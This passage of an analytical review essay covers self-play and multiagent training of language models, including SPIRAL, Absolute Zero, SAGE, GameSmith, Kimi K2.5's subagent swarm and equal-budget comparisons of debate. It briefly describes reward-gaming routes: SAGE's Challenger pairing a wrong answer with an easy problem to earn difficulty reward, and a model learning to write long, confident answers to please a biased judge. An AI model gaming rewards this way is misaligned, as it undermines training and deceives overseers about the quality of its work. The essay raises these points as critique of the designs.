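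Liu and colleagues think the models learned habits from the games that are also useful in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 look for such habits in the models' reasoning, and late in training it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. But a model could also have learned case-by-case analysis from its pretraining text, so these counts don't show that the habit came from poker.

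### One copy sets problems for the other

In the second design the model needs no game. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write short Python programs and then answer questions about them. Suppose the model, acting as proposer, writes a program that adds up the even numbers in a list, and suggests the input 3, 4, 7, 10. Python runs the program twice to check that it works and gives the same output both times, which here is 14. The same model, now acting as solver, can face three kinds of question:

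- **Predict the output.** The solver sees the program and the list, and should answer 14.
- **Find an input.** The solver sees the program and the output. Any list that produces 14 counts, including a list containing only 14.
- **Write the program.** The solver sees a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs. Python tests its program on the whole set, so memorising the visible examples doesn't work.

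The solver earns a reward when Python confirms its answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it earns nothing for a problem the solver always or never gets right. With eight attempts, a problem solved six times earns the proposer 0.25 and one solved once earns it 0.875.

This reward is largest for problems that the solver barely manages, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. Because the proposer gets nothing when every attempt fails, its best choice is a slightly easier problem. If the solver succeeds with probability p on each of eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, which is highest when p is about 26%. In *WIST*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a reward that peaks at 50%, where the solver has an equal mix of right and wrong attempts to learn from. Their proposer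 writes questions about web pages that the solver can't see.

Training with Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on coding and mathematics from 39.8 to 46.8. It raised the score of a version specialised in code from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best earlier model trained on human-made problems. However, that earlier model had started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B and reached 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. When the starting model was the same, the problems it made itself were therefore nearly as useful as problems that people had collected.

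In *SAGE*, Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one network to play four roles. A Challenger writes problems together with their answers or tests, a Planner outlines an approach, and a Solver carries it out. A Critic scores the problems and plans. Training starts from about 500 human-made problems, and a program checks the Solver's answers.

The Challenger's reward is the average of three scores: the Critic's rating of the problem, the share of the Solver's attempts that fail, and correct formatting. An impossible problem therefore gets the maximum difficulty score, unlike in Absolute Zero. If the Challenger attaches a wrong answer to an easy sum, the Solver will fail every time and the Challenger will be rewarded for it. To prevent this, the system discards any problem that the Critic scores below 0.7 and gives no credit for its difficulty. But the Critic is the same network as the Challenger,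 so it may well miss the Challenger's mistakes.

The extra roles made little difference. SAGE raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 47.6 to 50.1, while Absolute Zero's method reached 49.6 from the same starting point. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points, and Qwen3-4B-Base gained only 0.2.

### GameSmith and the number of games

SPIRAL's three simple games are a limited training environment. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write more games. One model describes the rules in plain English and another turns them into code. The second model can only fill in certain parts of a fixed template, such as which moves are legal and who has won. The template itself assigns the rewards and hides each player's private information, so a badly written game can't corrupt either. There are three templates, each based on one of SPIRAL's games.

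Code can run without crashing and still implement the wrong game, so Li and colleagues had a model from a different family write a second version from the same description, without seeing the first. A program then played the same moves in both versions. They rejected any game where the results differed, along with any duplicates. Of 80 proposed games, 75 passed the basic tests and 26 ended up in the collection.

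One faulty negotiation game passed the first set of tests because the players in them moved at random. Every trade on offer made at least one side worse off. Random players traded anyway, but sensible players never did, so all their games ended in a draw. Li and colleagues added a test with players that try to maximise their scores.

SPIRAL's three original games brought the total to 29 families. Changes to the rules, size and notation turned these into 336 variants, such as tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board or with the centre forbidden on the first move.

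Training had two stages. The model first imitated records of Qwen3-32B, a larger model, playing the games against itself, and then it played against its own copy. With hundreds of variants, a model plays each one too rarely for SPIRAL's running averages to be reliable. Li and colleagues replaced them with a baseline that borrows information from similar games:

b = (K × ȳ + 4m) / (K + 4)

Here ȳ is the average result of K other plays of the same game in the same role, and m is a prediction based on the results of earlier games with similar rules and sizes. If four other plays averaged +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the baseline is 0.3 and a win counts for 0.7. The method also subtracts an estimate of how good the position already was, so a move from a nearly won position earns less credit.

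The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct (12 billion parameters) | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Nearly all the rest of the gain came from imitating a larger model, which may not have required games. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.8 when it imitated the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of text. For Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems worked better than games by 5.8 points. The teacher's reasoning was essential, however, and imitating only its moves lowered Qwen3-4B-Base to 28.8.

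Training on more families of games improved transfer. Li and colleagues kept the number of recorded games fixed and varied how many families they came from. The average score rose from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23, and the largest gain came between four and eight. Recording more games from the same 29 families stopped helping after about 1,000. This agrees with the instruction-tuning experiments, where new tasks helped more than extra examples of old ones.

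But this experiment covered only the imitation stage, so it supports multitask training but doesn't show that self-play transfers better with more games. SPIRAL gives a little evidence on that question. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4% after self-play on Kuhn Poker alone and only 44.5% after self-play on all three games.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

Shao and colleagues (2025), whom Liu and colleagues cite, found a result that makes all of these gains harder to interpret. They used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems, but with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether an answer was correct. In one version, the rewards were random. Some Qwen models still improved a great deal, though the same method often failed on models from other families.

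Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something the model could already do. The training process probably strengthens habits the model already has, whatever the rewards are. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems when it sets out its working carefully and 30% when it doesn't. If it is careful half the time, it scores 50%. If training makes it careful 90% of the time, it scores 66% without having learned any mathematics.

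Most of the large gains from self-play are on Qwen base models, where this explanation is hardest to rule out. In SPIRAL, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's answers gained 1.4. With Absolute Zero, Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2. Large gains are not limited to Qwen, since another base model, OctoThinker-8B, gained 8.0 points in SPIRAL. But models that have already had extensive post-training gain much less, as one would expect if self-play mainly brings out existing abilities.

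SPIRAL's games show how poorly the base model used its abilities before self-play. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its games of tic-tac-toe, while a player choosing random moves won 24.5%. At a simple dice game that none of the models had trained on, the base model won 0.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model won 97.6%. A model that does worse than random moves is probably failing to follow the instructions, and many kinds of training would fix that. Across six games, the model trained by self-play won 59.5% on average, barely more than the instruction-tuned model's 57.6%. Absolute Zero had a similar result. Its self-play model scored 46.8, and Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.7 on the same tests.

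The size of a gain also depends on how well researchers get the base model to perform before training. On MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, Liu and colleagues measured 73.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base before this training, while Li and colleagues measured 57.0% for the same model in *WIST*. Both groups reported 78.2% afterward, so their gains were about 5 and 21 points, and I would trust the final scores more than either gain.

 

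### What the opponent adds

Liu and colleagues tested how much the opponent matters by replacing self-play with other opponents. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against random moves. When it trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, it improved for a while and then levelled off, with smaller gains than from self-play. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the self-play result, and they conclude that the model needs an opponent that improves along with it.

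However, the fixed opponent, Gemini, was also too strong for the model early in training. The model lost every game, and getting the same reward of −1 each time gave it almost nothing to learn from. Against a copy of itself, it won about half its games from the start. A well-matched opponent might therefore be enough, even if it never improved.

Liu and colleagues also report that the model kept winning 50% to 52% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself, which they take as a sign of continued learning. But two equal players who had both stopped learning would get about the same result. The games are also tiny. Perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so an autocurriculum in that game soon stops getting harder.

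In Absolute Zero, the proposer adapts to the solver. Zhao and colleagues also tested an untrained proposer, which still wrote problems but got no reward for choosing good ones. The final average fell from 46.8 to 45.4, so about four fifths of the 7-point gain remained. Using only one of the three kinds of question lowered the average more, to 43.3, so variety again seems to have mattered more than training the proposer to adapt.

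*WIST* also supports this. It compares its system with R-Zero, which invents problems without any outside material, and SPICE, which draws them from a fixed collection of documents. Qwen3-4B-Base started at 33.3 and reached 40.6 with R-Zero, 41.8 with SPICE and 43.1 with WIST. Most of the gain evidently didn't depend on where the problems came from.

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, used self-play to train specialised networks on four board games, then turned the networks' searches for good moves into written explanations for a language model to learn from. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. Explanations from a simple bot that followed fixed rules and played only moderately well raised it to 33.9, a gain of 9.8 points, so the networks' expert play added only 2.7 more. Neither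 source helped Llama-3.1-8B at mathematics, or Qwen3-8B when it was using its reasoning mode.

None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of playing against an opponent from the effect of extra training. A cleaner experiment would be to train a second copy of the model on the same games with randomly assigned results and measure how much of the gain remains.

### Training without an outside checker

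The rules of poker and the Python interpreter both provide a reliable verdict, which the model can't provide itself. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) studied what happens without such a verdict. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be telling the truth, so she is a knave and Bob is a knight.

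The model answered each puzzle several times, then repeatedly judged its own answers. Training made it favour answers it had usually judged correct over those it had usually judged wrong. For comparison, Qi and colleagues trained other copies using the true solutions.

Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, started at 31.0%. One round of judging itself raised its score to 40.7%, and the best schedule, which moved from easy puzzles to harder ones, raised it to 44.8%. The same schedule reached 53.3% with true solutions instead of the model's own judgments. A 12-billion-parameter model did much better when it could revise its answers after criticizing them. It reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with true solutions. The 1-billion-parameter model hardly improved, perhaps because it was too poor a judge.

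Self-judging raised the models' success rate on a single attempt but barely changed their success rate within 32 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found much the same pattern in ordinary reinforcement learning.

 

These results don't apply directly to SPIRAL or Absolute Zero, which both have outside checkers. But Qi and colleagues also gave their puzzles to two released Absolute Zero models, which solved 5.1% and 8.5% of them, while the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B solved 18.1%. The comparison is rough, since the Absolute Zero models had no instruction tuning, but practice at predicting what programs do had not made them good at logic puzzles.

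Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that self-play needs more attention to the data it generates, and support this with small experiments. In one experiment, two Qwen mathematics models trained repeatedly on answers they had labelled themselves. By the third round, the 7-billion-parameter model's score had risen from 45.3 to 50.6, and the smaller model's from 37.1 to 40.3. Later rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse, probably because labelling mistakes accumulated.

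Another experiment gave a variety score to 1,000 questions that a model made up, estimating how many distinct kinds of question there were. With no examples to start from, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. When the prompts drew on a set of 175 example tasks, the score reached 29.1. If self-generated practice needs variety to be useful, a model that invents everything itself may not produce enough.

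Yu and colleagues also tested how well models judge answers to tasks that no program can check. In each pair of answers, the worse one was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. GPT-5.1 preferred the better answer only 54% of the time, or 75% when it had a list of criteria. A model trained with such a judge could learn to write long, confident answers.

### Self-play at the largest laboratories

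Some researchers at large companies have published work on self-play. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described prover-verifier games, in which adversarial training made a model's solutions easier to follow. The Gemini model that set tasks for SIMA 2 and the agent that wrote DeepSeek's environments both resemble the proposer in Absolute Zero. But companies seldom publish their full training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much self-play contributed to their main models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

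Results from small models are not a safe guide to larger ones. Absolute Zero's gains grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion, and larger models were better at judging themselves. But the leading models may gain less, because they have already had a lot of reinforcement learning, and in SPIRAL the model that had already learned to reason gained least.

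## Language models trained to work in teams

Self-play usually produces a single model that works alone. Developers have also begun to run language models in teams, sometimes with a thousand or more agents on one project. This needs no special training, because a program can start many copies of a finished model and give them roles and a way to exchange messages. Running models in a team counts as multiagent training only if working with other agents changes their weights.

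Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has trained its models to coordinate or only runs several at once. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field up to May 2026, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had described how their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, run several workers in parallel, but hadn't disclosed whether they used reinforcement learning to train the workers to coordinate. The clearest public case of trained coordination was Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026.

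### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

Kimi K2.5 can act as a coordinator that writes instructions for up to 100 subagents, lets them search at the same time and combines their reports. This helps with requests such as finding the founding year and current enrolment of every veterinary school in Europe. A single agent would have to look up the schools one after another while its context filled with old web pages.

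According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), reinforcement learning changed only the coordinator. The subagents ran on earlier saved versions of the model with frozen weights, and training treated their reports like any other tool output. Moonshot chose this design because a team's final result does not reliably show which agents did good work. If two subagents find the right year and a third invents one, the coordinator may still answer correctly, and rewarding everyone would reinforce the invention. With the subagents frozen, only the coordinator has to learn, and its task is to divide the work and use what comes back.

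A coordinator in this kind of training tends to fall back on doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. The reward therefore has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the coordinator for creating subagents. On its own, this would encourage the coordinator to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards it when subagents complete their assignments. The last term scores the result. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on the result.

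Moonshot also limited each attempt by the length of its slowest path instead of by total work:

Critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub)

The sum runs over the stages of an attempt. S_main is the number of steps the coordinator takes in a stage, and max S_sub is the number taken by the slowest subagent. Suppose a job has three pieces that take 10, 12 and 30 steps. With one subagent per piece and one step by the coordinator, the job takes 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest piece evenly between two subagents reduces this to 16, although the total work stays the same. The training tasks, such as broad searches and large batches of downloads, were hard to finish within the limit by working one step at a time. The prompts included no instruction to use subagents, but the model used more of them as training went on.

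| Test | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large parallel jobs | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent, and it saved the most time at the highest target scores.

A single agent achieved about four fifths of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp, scoring 74.9%, when Moonshot let it discard its history as its context filled up. Subagents also save context space, since each has its own context and returns only its findings. The swarm could also use far more computing power. Kimi's launch post lists the BrowseComp limits as 15 steps for the coordinator and 100 for each subagent.

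These scores compare a trained swarm with a single agent. To measure what the training added, the swarm would have to be compared with an untrained coordinator using the same subagents. The training was also multiagent only in a limited sense, because only the coordinator learned, in effect, to use the subagents as a tool. Moonshot replaced small subagents with larger ones partway through, but unlike the agents in hide-and-seek, the coordinator had no partners or rivals that kept adapting.

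### Giving each agent its own credit

Training several agents together brings back the credit problem that Moonshot avoided. *Who Deserves the Reward?*, also from February 2026, addresses it with SHARP, a method that gives each agent separate credit for its contribution. The paper reports average improvements of 23.7% over single-agent methods and 14.1% over other multiagent methods on four sets of research questions. The benefit carried over to DocMathEval, a test of calculations based on documents. This is some evidence of transfer, though calculating from documents is fairly close to answering questions about them.

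*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual parts of a coordinator's plan. The plan specifies each agent's job, its capacity and whose work it depends on. During training, the method changes one of these entries and compares the rewards. If replacing a strong checker with a weak one turns a right answer into a wrong one, training reinforces only the choice of the strong checker. The trained coordinator had the best average score among the multiagent methods compared, on six reasoning and coding tests that are easy by current standards.

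Much of what a good team does still has no training method. Only two of the 84 works in Zhang's collection assigned rewards or credit to individual messages, and none explicitly trained a coordinator to decide when to stop.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and other team projects

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the task was to put a known argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and finished in 11 days, when people had expected the job to take years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task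 thought the result showed a lot about formalisation but nothing about mathematics.

Anthropic used a general-purpose research model and doesn't mention any training for teamwork. Organisation clearly mattered, since in early attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, and they succeeded only after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. The platform, which members of Columbia University's DAPLab helped build, links all the statements in one structure and tracks which depend on which (DAPLab, 2026), so an agent can see what is ready to prove next. The agents received little human direction. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them which major result to prioritise, and they followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof.

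In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes a second run, without Prove2Me or a researcher's steering. Its 1,000 agents ran on an early version of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model, took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first run. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and they shared notes and claimed tasks through an ordinary database.

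A better model could evidently do more of the organising itself, but Anthropic had also given the agents much of the plan. They received 59 intermediate statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run, so the speed-up can't be credited to the larger team alone.

The first run used about six billion output tokens, so the second used about two billion, or two million per agent. At the same pace, one agent would have needed more than three years to write as much. Teams are clearly faster when a project splits into thousands of pieces and a program can check each one. Neither run tested whether a single agent could eventually have finished the proof.

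Other teams have produced software and new mathematics. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000, and that it can build the Linux kernel. Google (2026) says that teams running on Gemini 3.7 Flash solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

Working in parallel is harder when nobody has defined the pieces in advance. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), written for the coding-agent company Cognition, says that agents writing code at the same time often made conflicting choices about style and unusual cases. The designs that worked for Cognition let several agents contribute ideas but kept the code-writing in a single sequence. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat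 one another as tools, but struggle when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Kimi K2.5's training covers only the easier case, in which agents treat one another as tools.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

A team of five makes at least five times as many calls to a model as one agent that answers once, so it might do better even if its members didn't interact. In an early research system at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 directed several subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and the team beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. Anthropic would have to give Opus 4 alone the same computing budget as the whole team to find out how much the teamwork contributed.

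Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine studies with this problem in mind. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, five agents answered a question separately and then debated it. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a simple vote among the five answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, and the debate was right 71.5% of the time. The gain came from repeated independent attempts, and the debate reduced it.

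Debate also costs much more than that vote. If K agents answer in each of T rounds and read the others' previous answers, they use as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

k = KT + (T − 1) K (K − 1) r

Here r is the fraction of tokens in one separate attempt that belong to the answer. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, r is 0.5 and k is 20, so a fair test would compare this debate with a single model that can answer 20 times.

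Debate can lower accuracy because agents talk one another out of right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose each round corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. After one round, agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 66%, while agents that start at 80% fall to 78%. The break-even point is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. Real agents' rates won't be this constant, but the calculation shows how the same discussion could help a weak model and hurt a strong one.

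The pattern holds beyond Choi and colleagues' study. In all eight studies that compared teams with repeated sampling or with a baseline given the same budget, the teams did worse on average, by about 4 percentage points overall. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested three families of models on questions that require several linked facts. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, one agent consistently matched or beat the teams. A likely reason is that agents lose information when they pass on their work, since a summary can leave out an important detail.

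These are mostly questions that fit into one prompt. When every agent reads the same prompt, messages can add thinking but no new information about the answer. Teams have more to gain when each member knows something different. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the example of three agents who each hold a random bit, where the answer is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. Any two agents can only guess, but all three together can answer with certainty. But teams still have to share what they know and combine it correctly. In an experiment that split the evidence among agents, the debating team scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

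Better organisation can improve a team's results on the same budget. *SwarmResearch* (2026) had a coordinator direct coding agents on 15 open-ended optimisation problems. With $50 per problem for each system, it beat another multiagent design, CORAL, on ten problems and tied on two. Both systems were teams, so this doesn't show that either would beat a single agent with the same budget.

The equal-budget results are good evidence against the idea that copies of a model reason better by discussing a problem. They are weaker evidence against trained teamwork, because the models used in debates usually have not been trained to debate. A fair test of the multiagent route would give a trained team and a single agent equal computing power in training and in use.

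### AGI as a collective

A team would contribute more to general capability if it could do kinds of work that none of its members can do alone. Ngo has argued for thinking about AGI as a collective, because a developer that has trained one general system can run many copies of it. The copies, each already general, could specialise and learn from one another, and might together outdo a single copy much as a civilisation outdoes a single person.

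*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that AGI may first emerge as a "patchwork AGI", a group of agents that are each below that level. Agents with complementary skills might form automated companies, or trade in markets whose prices combine information that no single agent has. Part of the argument is that a narrow specialist may cost less than a general model for some jobs.

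The natural reply is that a team gets its breadth from its members. A chess engine and a translation program have two skills between them, but neither can learn draughts, even if they exchange messages. Companies achieve far more than any individual could, but they consist of people who can each learn a new job. The comparison with human institutions therefore supports Ngo's version better than the patchwork.

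Specialist programs can still combine their skills: one that designs experiments and another that controls a laboratory robot could together test a hypothesis that neither could test alone. But it takes broad ability to recognise that the task needs both programs, divide it between them and judge the results. Kimi K2.5 avoids this difficulty because its coordinator and subagents are versions of the same broad model.

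One experiment in *SwarmResearch* used a cheaper model, MiniMax-M2.5, for the subagents. The coordinator only chose which earlier solution the next subagent should build on, and couldn't suggest ideas or write instructions. MiniMax-M2.5 struggled even to make that choice, so the researchers used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the coordinator.
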